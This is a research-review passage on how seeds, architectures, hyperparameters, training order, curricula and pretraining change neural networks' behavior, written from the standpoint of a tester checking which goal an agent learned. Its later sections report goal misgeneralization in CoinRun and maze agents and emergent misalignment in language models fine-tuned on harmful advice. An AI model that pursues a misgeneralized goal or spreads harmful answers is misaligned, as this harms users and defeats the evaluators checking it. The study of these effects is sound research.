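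Zaidi and colleagues also compared two ensembles of 30 networks. Normalized disagreement, which is disagreement divided by the members' average error rate, was 94.6% in the ensemble with varied architectures and 76.7% in the one with a single architecture. At first sight, varying the architecture raises disagreement by almost a quarter.

Their other results make that figure hard to generalize. For ensembles of ten, they built seed ensembles from three fixed designs: one they found by random search and two from earlier work, AmoebaNet and DARTS. They built the varied ensembles with two search methods, one random and one that repeatedly alters promising designs.

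| Ensemble of ten | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds of the random-search design | 82.3% | 83.1% | 74.2% |
| Seeds of AmoebaNet | 94.7% | 94.6% | 73.7% |
| Seeds of DARTS | 93.2% | 93.5% | 74.9% |
| Varied designs, random search | 94.8% | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Varied designs, altered step by step | 94.3% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the predictions of AmoebaNets trained from different seeds disagreed about as much as those of networks with different architectures. Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 categories, was the only one where both varied-architecture ensembles came out ahead of all three fixed-architecture ensembles, and the margin was just two or three points. How much an ensemble gains from varied architectures depends heavily on which single architecture it is compared with, because some architectures are far more sensitive to their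 seed than others.

These numbers are compatible with the clusters on the map, because the disagreement rate measures how far apart an ensemble's members are, not where they lie. Seeds of AmoebaNet could differ widely from one another and still all behave unlike an agent of another design. High disagreement within a seed ensemble therefore doesn't show that it covers other architectures.

Some architectural changes are too small to matter much. Zaidi and colleagues took five more designs and made 20 variants of each, changing a single detail such as one operation or connection. After training, the variants clustered around the design they came from and had similar error rates. A tester who varies the architecture only slightly may therefore sample roughly the same region as before.

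A side experiment compared several ways of varying ensemble members on badly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The seed ensemble of a fixed design got 43.3% of these images wrong. Varying only the network's depth and width lowered the error rate to 42.1%, and varying the learning rate and weight penalty lowered it to 40.8%. Varying the connections and operations lowered it to 38.1% or 34.9%, depending on the search method. A lower error rate is only indirect evidence of variety because it can have other causes, such as selection. The researchers used other corrupted images to choose the members of every ensemble except the seed ensemble.

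### From a new seed to new data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared these and other changes on one scale. They trained or collected 82 classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and grouped them by how their training differed from that of a reference ResNet-50, one of the most common designs. Of these, 51 used other hyperparameters, 17 used other architectures, two used other training objectives and 12 were trained on other data. They also trained the reference recipe again from a new random start.

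The researchers paired the reference network with each of the others and counted the photos that exactly one of the two got right. This differs slightly from the disagreement rate, which also includes photos that both networks get wrong in different ways. The main comparison used only the networks with 74% to 78% accuracy, about 50 in total, to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the results.

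The appendix lists every network, which allows the size of each step to be worked out:

| What differs from the reference | Networks | Photos only one gets right (average) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1 | 8.5% | – |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | about 9.5% | 8.5–11.3% |
| Architecture | 17 | 11.7% | 10.3–14.7% |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.6% | 12.5–12.8% |
| Training data | 4 | 18.4% | 12.5–23.0% |

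The networks' errors become less alike from top to bottom but remain far from independent. If two networks were each about 76% accurate and made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on 36% of photos.

The hyperparameter row averages mild and drastic changes. The figure was about 8.7% with weight penalties of 0.00005 and 0.0002, and 8.5% with 10% dropout. A new seed also gave 8.5%, so such small differences could easily be chance. The higher values came mostly from extreme settings, such as 70% dropout (10.6%) or very strong label smoothing. If a developer changed the weight penalty only slightly, a seed ensemble would probably capture nearly all of the disagreement on ordinary photos.

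The accuracy limits excluded some hyperparameter settings entirely. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tried strong versions of DropBlock, which blanks out whole regions of a network's feature maps during training, and some of these networks reached only 27% accuracy. A developer would discard such a network, so a tester can reasonably leave it out too, as long as the agent under test is known to be competent.

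Several features of the design make the steps harder to interpret. The categories partly nest. A new architecture usually came with hyperparameters tuned for it, a new objective often came with a new architecture, and the networks trained on other data differed in almost everything, so each row shows the combined effect of several changes. The seed row comes from a single pair of networks, so we can't tell how much that figure varies. The ranges also overlap. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone, which counts as a change of architecture, split with the reference on 14.7% of photos, while a smaller transformer first trained on a larger collection, which counts as a change of data, split with it on only 12.5%.

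The largest differences came from networks trained on new data with a new objective. CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with captions from the web, and the versions tested had never trained on ImageNet in the usual way. ALIGN had 75.5% accuracy, about the same as the reference network, but disagreed with it on 23.0% of photos.

CLIP's differences from the reference network also followed a pattern. CLIP tended to do better on photos of human-made things, and the reference network on photos of nature. Networks with different architectures had their own strengths too, but these didn't line up with particular categories. Differences that follow a pattern matter especially to a tester, as a little algebra shows.

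### How much of the disagreement comes from the recipe

Decades ago, engineers of safety-critical software asked how often two versions of a program, written independently by different teams, would fail on the same input. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) applies a classic answer, the Littlewood–Miller model, to neural networks. The model's central idea is that some inputs are harder than others, and that the development method affects which inputs are hard.

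Let $p_r(x)$ be the probability that a network trained with recipe $r$ gets image $x$ wrong, taken over seeds. The probability that two networks, one from recipe $r$ and one from recipe $s$, both fail on a randomly chosen image is

$$\operatorname{E}[p_r\,p_s] = \operatorname{E}[p_r]\operatorname{E}[p_s] + \operatorname{Cov}(p_r, p_s)$$

The first term on the right is what we would expect if the networks failed independently. If both networks come from the same recipe, the covariance is the variance of $p_r$, which can't be negative. Networks that differ only in their seed therefore share at least as many failures as independent ones would, and they share more whenever some images are harder than others. With two different recipes, the covariance can be smaller, or even negative if the images that are hard for one recipe are easy for the other.

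The same quantities show how much of the disagreement a seed ensemble would miss. Write $D_{rs}$ for the share of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right, and $D_{rr}$ for the same share when both come from recipe $r$. Then

$$D_{rs} = \frac{D_{rr} + D_{ss}}{2} + \operatorname{E}\big[(p_r - p_s)^2\big]$$

The first part is the disagreement between seeds of the same recipe, averaged over the two recipes. The second is the squared difference between the two recipes' average behavior on each image, averaged over images. These correspond to the within-recipe and between-recipe terms of the law of total variance, applied to each image separately.

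Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured $D_{rr}$ only for the reference recipe, where it was 8.5%. If every other recipe had the same disagreement between seeds, dividing 8.5% by each average in the table would give the share of the variance that seeds account for. This rough estimate is about 90% when hyperparameters differ, 73% when the architecture differs, and 46% when the training data differ. The assumption can be far from true, since Zaidi and colleagues found that some designs vary much more between seeds than others. If the other architectures vary more than ResNet-50, the true share for seeds is higher than 73%.

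By this estimate, seed ensembles would miss only about a quarter of the variance that comes with a change of architecture. But the estimate is for single photos, and a tester usually wants to measure a general tendency, such as how often an agent goes left across a thousand levels.

The random mistakes that Jordan found on ordinary photos largely cancel out when averaged over a whole test set, but differences between recipes don't necessarily. If one recipe produces networks that are consistently worse on photos of human-made things, the difference will remain after averaging over a thousand such photos. Seeds can therefore account for most of the disagreement on single photos but very little of the difference in overall behavior.

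### Larger differences on unfamiliar images

Tests on corrupted photos point the same way. Rosales and colleagues drew lines across ImageNet photos and measured how well a range of published networks still recognized them. Three of these networks were almost equally accurate on the original photos:

| Network | Original photos | Photos with lines |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first trained without labels | 75.3% | 21.8% |
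| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 74.8% | 51.1% |

The gap of about one point on ordinary photos grew to 29 points. The first two networks have the same architecture and the same number of weights, so about 13 of those points come from the way they were trained. Jordan found a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point between seeds on sketches of objects. The two results can't be compared exactly, because the images are different and Rosales and colleagues did not vary the seed. Still, it seems unlikely that a seed ensemble of ordinary ResNet-50s could have predicted the behavior of the EfficientNet.

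The cause of the remaining difference is less certain, because the EfficientNet has more than twice as many weights as the ResNet-50 and its developers trained it with their own settings. Rosales and colleagues argue that architecture matters more than size, because the smallest transformer they tested, with 28 million weights, coped better with the lines than convolutional networks two or three times as large. But they tested only one network of each kind, and that transformer was also more accurate than some of the larger networks on the original photos.

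They then combined 14 varied networks into all 364 possible groups of three. They measured variety in the networks' predictions and in their attributions, which are estimates of how much each pixel contributed to an answer. In further experiments, they compared the networks' internal activity. They conclude that differences in architecture increase variety by all three measures. If so, two networks with different architectures may give the same answer for different reasons, and a test in which those reasons lead to different answers could distinguish them.

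Recipes don't always matter more than seeds. In the experiments with BERT and with maze agents, seeds alone produced very large differences in overall behavior. The relative effect of recipes and seeds depends on the test, so a ratio measured on ImageNet photos can't be applied to an agent's choice between two goals.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found, mainly in seed ensembles, that disagreement among members added little information about whether an input was unfamiliar beyond a single network's confidence. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but single networks were also less confident on them. On familiar and unfamiliar images where the members were equally uncertain, they disagreed by almost the same amount. A tester therefore shouldn't take close agreement among confident surrogates as evidence that agents from other recipes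 would agree with them too.

### Why a better ensemble may not have better coverage

Wenzel and colleagues and Zaidi and colleagues both found that ensembles with more varied members were usually more accurate. This doesn't show that these ensembles better represent the range of possible agents. Both groups picked members based on how well the ensemble performed on validation data, and accuracy measures how often the ensemble's predictions are correct, not how well its members cover that range.

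Both teams trained a large pool of networks and selected the few that worked best together. Zaidi and colleagues usually trained 400 networks and kept ten. This selection favors networks whose mistakes offset one another, so the members can differ more than randomly drawn networks would. As an extreme illustration, two random draws from a normal distribution are on average 1.1 standard deviations apart, while the highest and lowest of 50 draws are on average 4.5 apart. The teams' procedures were far milder because they chose members for the quality of the combined prediction, not for distance.

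Selection can also remove variety, because it discards networks that would lower the ensemble's score. That is its purpose for an engineer building a classifier, but it may be a mistake for a tester. If developers sometimes release agents with odd settings and mediocre performance, the surrogates should include some similar ones. A selected ensemble can therefore exaggerate some kinds of variety and leave out others, and its spread does not match that of the recipes a developer would plausibly use.

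Zaidi and colleagues checked whether selection explained their gains in accuracy. They trained pools of up to 400 seeds of a single architecture and selected ensemble members from them in the same way. Selection improved these ensembles, but they remained less accurate than the ensembles with varied architectures for the same amount of computation. So varying the architecture improved accuracy beyond what selection alone achieved. The control doesn't show how often an unselected network from a new recipe would fall within either ensemble's range.

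An ensemble's accuracy is a poor measure of its coverage, because accuracy depends on the members' combined prediction. As in the example of the left and right paths, a range can have the right center and still leave out many agents.

Research on when variety helps an ensemble has the same limitation. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, start from a simple identity:

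$$L_{\text{ensemble}} = L_{\text{members}} - G$$

Here $L_{\text{members}}$ is the average loss of the individual networks, $L_{\text{ensemble}}$ is the loss of their averaged prediction, and $G$ measures how much the members' predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. More variety lowers the ensemble's loss, provided that it raises $G$ by more than it raises the members' average loss.

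The researchers trained 574 ensembles, many of them with an extra term in the loss that rewarded members for differing. This reward improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no clear effect on another 29%. In one series, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 70.2% with a strong reward for differing. Rewarding members for being similar left 74% of 149 large ensembles at least as good as before.

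Abe and colleagues attribute this to large classifiers being confident and right about most images. The ensemble's members can differ more on such an image only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. The training method cannot restrict the extra variety to images the ensemble would have gotten wrong, and most of the predictions it changed had been correct.

Varying the architecture can avoid this trade-off, because networks with different architectures can perform equally well. The researchers formed over 1,000 ensembles, each made of four networks with similar performance. For networks at a given level of performance, ensembles of mixed architectures generally gave more varied predictions than ensembles of one architecture, and performed slightly better. But the predictions varied less as the networks improved. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which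 gave very similar predictions whatever their architecture.

Abe and colleagues make a good case for engineers to choose stronger networks over more varied ones, but their finding leaves open the different problem of testing agents' goals. Strong classifiers agree on ordinary photos because each photo has a right answer and training pushes every network toward it, whatever the recipe. When two goals both earn full reward in training but later call for different actions, training doesn't push agents toward the same goal in this way. Good models' agreement on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that recipes matter little in a test of goals.

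Rewarding members for differing would widen the spread and might well bring more unseen agents inside it, but the finding doesn't mean that this would give the tester a better range. The width would depend on how strongly the tester rewarded differences, and hardly any developer trains agents that way. A range that is too wide is also a problem because the ranges for two goals then overlap.

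## How training order, schedule and earlier training change the result

A tester who varies seeds, hyperparameters and architectures may still give every surrogate the same training history. The agent under test may have seen its tasks in a different order, started from weights trained for another purpose, or stopped training at a different point. Recent experiments on how much this matters, mostly with language models, have had mixed results. A short early phase of training can have effects that persist through long later training, and the order of training stages can determine which of two conflicting rules a model follows. But several apparent effects of order and schedule shrank or disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment, enlarged the test or corrected the data.

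### Two meanings of path dependence

Alignment researchers call training path-dependent if the details of the training process change the final model's behavior. The term covers at least two properties. One is variance across runs, or how much the final models differ when only the seed changes. The other is sensitivity to the setup, or how much they differ when two developers follow broadly the same plan but implement the details differently. The researchers who drew this distinction guessed that the two go together, but said they had no proof. In the law of total variance, the first corresponds to within-recipe spread and the second to between-recipe spread.

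In a disputed toy example, a two-layer network, 500 units wide, learns to classify simple data. Training it with an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the total size of the weights, produces a different boundary between the classes than ordinary training does. If the penalty applies only for about the first 100 steps, the network ends up with a boundary that ordinary runs don't reach, and keeps it for at least 5,000 more steps.

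One side took this as proof of path dependence, even in a setting where it should be weakest. If only one in $10^{15}$ random starts leads to a different result, picking it out takes about 50 bits of information, which a simple nudge early in training can supply. The other side agreed that a deliberate nudge can change the result but didn't want to call this path dependence. They argued that if ordinary runs all end alike, the path makes no practical difference.

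The second side is right for a tester who knows the recipe and can rely on a seed ensemble. A tester who doesn't know the recipe has to side with the first, because one developer's ordinary run may include a warm-up phase that another would regard as a deliberate push, and adding seeds from a recipe without that phase won't reproduce its effect. That tester needs to cover only the pushes that developers plausibly make, unless the developer may have wanted to defeat the test.

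### How early training leaves traces

A linear model shows how earlier training can survive later training without affecting ordinary test scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, work out what happens when such a model, with weights $\theta$, trains on a task until it stops improving:

$$\theta' = (I-P)\,\theta + P\,w^\star$$

Here $w^\star$ is a set of weights that solves the task, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the task's inputs lie, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. On inputs like those in training, the output depends only on $w^\star$. When an input points partly in a new direction, the output also depends on $(I-P)\,\theta$, the part of the weights that training left unchanged, and therefore on where the model started and what it learned before. Fine-tuning a whole language model is measurably different from training a linear one, and Chen and colleagues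 treat the formula as a source of intuition that cannot predict the size of any effect.

A similar leftover may explain a result in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which trained 270 small transformers (the design behind today's language models) to recognize balanced parentheses. Two rules fit the training examples: answer yes when a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or answer yes only when they are also properly nested. On strings where the rules disagree, some models followed neither and answered yes whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They didn't use this shortcut on strings like those in training, where it would have lowered their accuracy.

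Many one-layer models seemed to go through a phase of using the shortcut on unfamiliar strings. Of 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each update, 18 still used it at the end of training. With weight decay, every one-layer model ended up counting parentheses. The researchers suggest that models learn the shortcut early, that later training suppresses it only on familiar inputs, and that weight decay removes it. If so, whether behavior learned early in training persists depends on weight decay.

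Starting weights can matter more than architecture. Researchers compared four kinds of network using meta-learning, which here means searching for starting weights from which a network learns a certain type of problem well. They meta-trained 430 models on three tasks. Differences between the architectures shrank substantially and in some cases disappeared. Where differences remained, the architectures that did well from ordinary starting weights also tended to gain more from meta-training. All four kinds still generalized poorly to problems very different from those in meta-training. If an agent began from weights shaped by earlier training, a tester who starts every surrogate from random weights can therefore misjudge the effect of architecture.

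The effects of early training can also survive at a much larger scale. Pre-pretraining means briefly training a language model on artificial symbol sequences before training it on ordinary text. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested it on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they trained a model for 500 steps on artificial sequences and then for 10,000 steps on 21 billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text. They compared it with a model that skipped the first phase and with one that spent those 500 steps on ordinary text.

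Training on bracket matching raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Extra steps on ordinary text changed the average by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the same sizes. The gain from bracket matching didn't fade with longer training. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Marin, a data mixture of mostly web text, the gain was 1.1 points after 21 billion tokens and 1.2 after 100 billion.

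Early training could also do lasting harm. When the artificial task was removing duplicate symbols from a list, the 3-billion-parameter models scored 7.2 points lower on average and did worse on all four data mixtures.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent evidence for earlier suggestions that bracket matching teaches models something about grammar. Only one of 12 combinations of model size and data showed a grammar gain larger than its variation between checkpoints (saved versions of a model from one run). The clearest improvement was in retrieving words from earlier in a long text.

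This study's weak point is how few seeds it uses. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran three seeds for only one comparison, bracket matching against no pre-pretraining at 3 billion parameters on Marin. Every other result comes from single runs, and the variation they report is between checkpoints of one run, which is a poor measure of variation between seeds. Luck could therefore explain a one-point gain in a single pair of runs, though almost certainly not a seven-point drop that recurs on four mixtures.

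### Order matters most when the data conflict

Chen and colleagues also ran the most thorough comparison of training order with random variation, using 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 language models. In their main tests, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of mathematical skills, such as algebra and combinatorics, either one after the other or in a shuffled mixture, always with the same examples.

The order of training on two skills had no reliable effect. Among six pairs of skills, the largest difference between the two orders was 6.2 points in summed accuracy, large enough to look real in a test with three seeds. When Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment twice, the difference was 1.0 point in the opposite direction and 1.5 points in the original one. Variation between seeds accounted for only about a fifth of the variance among the three results. That fraction probably understates the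 procedure's stability, because the researchers chose the pair for its extreme result. Even so, a tester who computes error bars from a few seeds may be too confident that two training orders differ.

Shuffling did reliably raise summed accuracy. It scored 4.8 points higher than teaching the skills one after the other and did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. About three quarters of the gain came from the skill that the model would otherwise have learned first and then partly forgotten.

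The most relevant result for a tester comes from training data with conflicting answer formats. Chen and colleagues split one set of problems in half and wrote the answers differently in each half, for instance as numerals in one and words in the other. They then compared training on the two halves shuffled together with training on one half after the other. The table shows, in percentage points, how shuffling changed the results over eight seeds.

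| The two halves | Total accuracy | Share of correct answers in the convention taught last |
|---|---|---|
| Both use numerals | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Numerals and words | +0.2 | −26.8 |
| True answers and answers with 1 added | −0.5 | −44.3 |
| Conflicting, but the prompt states the convention | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Arrangement hardly changed how many problems the models solved, but it strongly affected which convention they used. Models trained in two stages mostly adopted the last one. A short calculation shows why. Suppose one half of the data calls for an output $a$, the other half calls for $b$, and the halves contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ examples. A model that minimizes squared error on the shuffled data settles on

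$$\frac{n_A\,a+n_B\,b}{n_A+n_B}$$

whereas a model that finishes its training on the second half ends at $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both schedules give the same result.

The effect held up when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the data and repeated the comparison between numerals and words twice. It also appeared in models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, though only weakly in the smallest, which had barely learned to write answers in words. Neither making both halves harder nor combining two subjects that don't contradict each other had any effect.

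The fine order of the data mattered little. In one experiment, the training data alternated between blocks from its two halves. Making the blocks up to 27 times longer left the models' choices close to those of models trained on shuffled data. The choices began to shift only when each half formed one unbroken block in every pass through the data, and shifted strongly only when the model finished all its training on one half before starting the other. A tester may therefore need to reproduce the main stages of an agent's training, but not the order of the data within each stage.

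Chen and colleagues gave models contradictory answers to the same kind of question. This differs from a test of goals such as CoinRun, where "get the coin" and "go right" never conflict in the training levels. Brown and Young's maze agents sometimes kept a preference for features of their first goal through a second stage of training, which seems to contradict the rule that the last stage determines behavior. The linear model allows for both results, because in it later training overrides earlier training only where the two conflict.

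Studies of curricula mostly test whether a planned order improves performance, and their results conflict. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests pretraining language models on text that gradually gets harder. For three such models, the researchers shuffled the data seen up to the best checkpoint and trained on it again. The shuffled runs did worse, so part of the benefit came from the order.

*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trains a language model in five steps to design neural networks. A model trained on the steps in random order matched or beat the curriculum-trained model at three of the five. The comparison used one random order and one seed, so it can't show how much results vary between orders. Neither study measures how a curriculum changes behavior in situations where the training data don't determine it.

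### Which levels an agent trains on

In reinforcement learning, a recipe also determines which levels an agent plays and how often, which can sharply affect the agent's goals. Langosco and colleagues report that their CoinRun agents' habit of running right was consistent across several seeds. A tester with only those agents might conclude that training in CoinRun reliably produces this goal. Yet placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly weakened the habit, and doing so in more levels weakened it further. Sensitivity to the setup was high while variance across seeds was apparently low, so the two kinds of path dependence don't always occur together.

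The coin had some influence even on the agents that had never seen it misplaced. An agent running right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss it if it were invisible. The real agents missed it somewhat less often.

The change was more gradual in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents on regions of different sizes. Larger regions made agents better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but the agents still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Surrogates trained to seek cheese could therefore differ in how strongly they favor the corner, depending on how widely the tester scattered the cheese.

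The share of unusual levels needed to prevent a wrong goal also depends on the environment and the training method. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that agents can still learn the wrong goal when only a small share of training levels distinguishes it from the right one. It compares choosing levels at random with using curricula that favor levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that the agent earns much less reward than it could. An agent that always runs right has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so these curricula show it more of those levels. They often prevented the wrong goal when random selection did not.

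The exception was Keys and Chests, a game in which agents use keys to open chests and earn reward only for the chests. One of the regret-based methods did worse than random selection there, and the researchers point to the difficulty of estimating regret. So two developers could start with the same levels and reward, choose different curricula, and end up with agents that pursue different goals.

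### When training stops

A model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs can keep changing after its accuracy on familiar inputs has leveled off. All the parenthesis classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings within 900,000 training examples, but by 975,000, only 53% had settled on one of the two rules for unfamiliar strings. Models that learned the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had reached high accuracy on the training data. A developer who stops training as soon as accuracy is high may release a model that would have followed a different rule with more training.

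Comparisons between training recipes also depend on when training stops. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the lead switched between two skill orders three times during a single run. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two 3-billion-parameter models, one of which had first been trained on bracket matching. On a grammar test, that model was 3.1 points behind the other after 21 billion tokens, 10.3 behind after 42 billion and 1.3 ahead after 84 billion. Over the same period, its lead in average benchmark score stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 points. Some behaviors therefore seem far more sensitive to the stopping point than others. Researchers who train cooperative agents make use of the differences between checkpoints by drawing training partners from past ones.

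*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) illustrates how easily an experiment can confuse the effect of training length with the effect of earlier training. It studies preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers, and varies $\beta$, which controls how closely the model stays to its original behavior. Some models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$. Others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01, so they differed from the first group in both earlier training and total steps.

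Across five seeds, the first group averaged +0.29 on a measure of logical ability and the second −0.12. The paper attributes the drop to the earlier, higher setting. But the second group also trained for twice as long, which could explain the drop instead. Separating the two explanations would require a third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01. The statistical evidence is moderate. The main test gave a p-value of 0.032, while a rank-based test gave 0.0625, the lowest value it can produce with five pairs.

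### Equal scores, different histories

Choosing surrogates that behave like the agent on standard tests may not make up for not knowing the agent's training history. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares language models that performed alike in instruction following, refusals and general ability after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The models diverged when they all received the same further training, and the difference depended on the data they had seen late in pretraining.

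This matters if a tester makes surrogates by fine-tuning an existing model toward each candidate goal. Two starting models with the same scores may respond differently to that fine-tuning, so the tester may need several starting models as well as several seeds.

A model's probabilities can retain traces of earlier training that its answers no longer show. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that were trained on a behavior and then trained in the reverse direction until their behavior scores returned to the starting level. These models still gave the first stage's data a higher probability than the original model did. The difference generally grew with the length of the first stage, and it appeared with all three seeds.

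A model's internal activity can also reveal the order of its training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned language models on six datasets in sequence, then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. On one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier distinguished material from the first and sixth stages with about 85% accuracy. When a model had trained on all six datasets mixed together, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. With access to an agent's weights, a tester could use such traces to rule out some histories, but the traces don't show that the agent would act differently because of its history.

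### Attempts to change how one narrow fine-tuning generalizes

Emergent misalignment is a closer parallel to an ambiguous goal. A language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have seen this in several model families. The narrow data don't determine how the model should behave on other questions, so small changes in training might lead to different outcomes.

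Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to produce such outcomes by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the rate changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or moved it up and down in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but gave clearly less harmful answers elsewhere. The table shows the largest difference in harmlessness within such a pair, on a scale from 0 to 100.

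| Questions in the test | General questions | Harmfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 (general) or 320 (harmfulness) | 4.1 | 2.1 |

With 24 questions, some schedules seemed to lead to much safer models, but the gaps nearly disappeared with more questions. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so if the gaps were only noise, they would have fallen from 18.8 to about 6.5 and from 15.7 to about 4.3. They fell even further, which leaves little sign of a real difference. How harmful a model became depended mainly on how well it had learned the training data.

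Zhang and colleagues therefore found no strong alternative generalization. They tested one model, one set of training data and schedules of roughly 300 steps, all starting from the same fine-tuned weights. Within those limits, the result suggests that a tester gains little by varying the schedule once surrogates have learned the data equally well.

Another apparent effect of training history turned out to come from the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. The harmful behavior disappeared after 40 examples of good advice and didn't return in the third stage, so the good advice seemed to have given the model lasting protection.

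Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, renewed training on bad advice made the model misaligned again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. The test used only eight questions, with 50 answers to each, so small differences between stages are hard to interpret. A tester who varied the order of these stages without checking answer length would have attributed an effect of the data to the training history.

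The type of task in the training data can also change where misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful examples of four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing, in three subject areas. The harmful behavior spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A tester who knows only that an agent was trained on "bad medical data" is therefore missing an important detail, namely which task the examples covered.

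Askin and colleagues then examined the effect of pretraining, using an artificial language in which they could control everything a small model had seen. Every prompt had two coherent answers, and they labeled one of them misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained each model to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject.

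On the easiest task, the rate of misaligned answers in other subjects rose by 15 to 18 percentage points whatever the pretraining mix. On the hardest task, the increase grew from about 7 points to 15 as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining went up. Part of this growth could have come from the fine-tuned subject becoming more misaligned, but the increase in other subjects also grew as a share of the increase in the fine-tuned subject, from 20% to 37%. Surrogates made from a single pretrained model might therefore predict the agent's behavior reliably on tasks it had learned well but very poorly on harder ones.

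## How language models differ between seeds and between model families

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. During pretraining, a network with random weights learns to predict ordinary text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and other developers often fine-tune the model further. Each stage has its own seed, but most experiments repeat only the last stage because pretraining costs far more. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, for example, all started from the same pretrained weights. Surrogates fine-tuned from one pretrained model share all earlier training, so only chance in fine-tuning makes them differ.

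The seeds of both stages contribute to the within-recipe spread. If $r$ is the recipe and $b$ is the pretrained model that one run of it happened to produce, the within-recipe variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B \mid r) = \operatorname{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}(B \mid r, b)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_b\big(\operatorname{E}[B \mid r, b]\big)$$

Fine-tuning one pretrained model with many seeds estimates $\operatorname{Var}(B \mid r, b)$ for that model, but estimating the variance between pretraining runs requires several pretraining runs.

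### Repeating pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The 45 new runs and the originals give ten runs per size. The seed determined the starting weights and the shuffling and packing of the training text.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds, and so was the course of training. Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

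$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If a test has four options per question and models choose each equally often, two runs with that kappa give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers whose loss suddenly jumped during training and whose accuracy dropped. This didn't happen to any of the smaller models. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how common such jumps are, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A developer who noticed the jump would probably restart the run, so a tester may not need to cover such models.

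Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that the same models assign to the next token. They used five seeds per size, 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities:

$$\operatorname{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

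The similarity between seeds went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the models resemble each other without having learned anything.
2. From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they move sharply apart as they begin to use context, each in its own way, although all of them keep improving.
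4. After that, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

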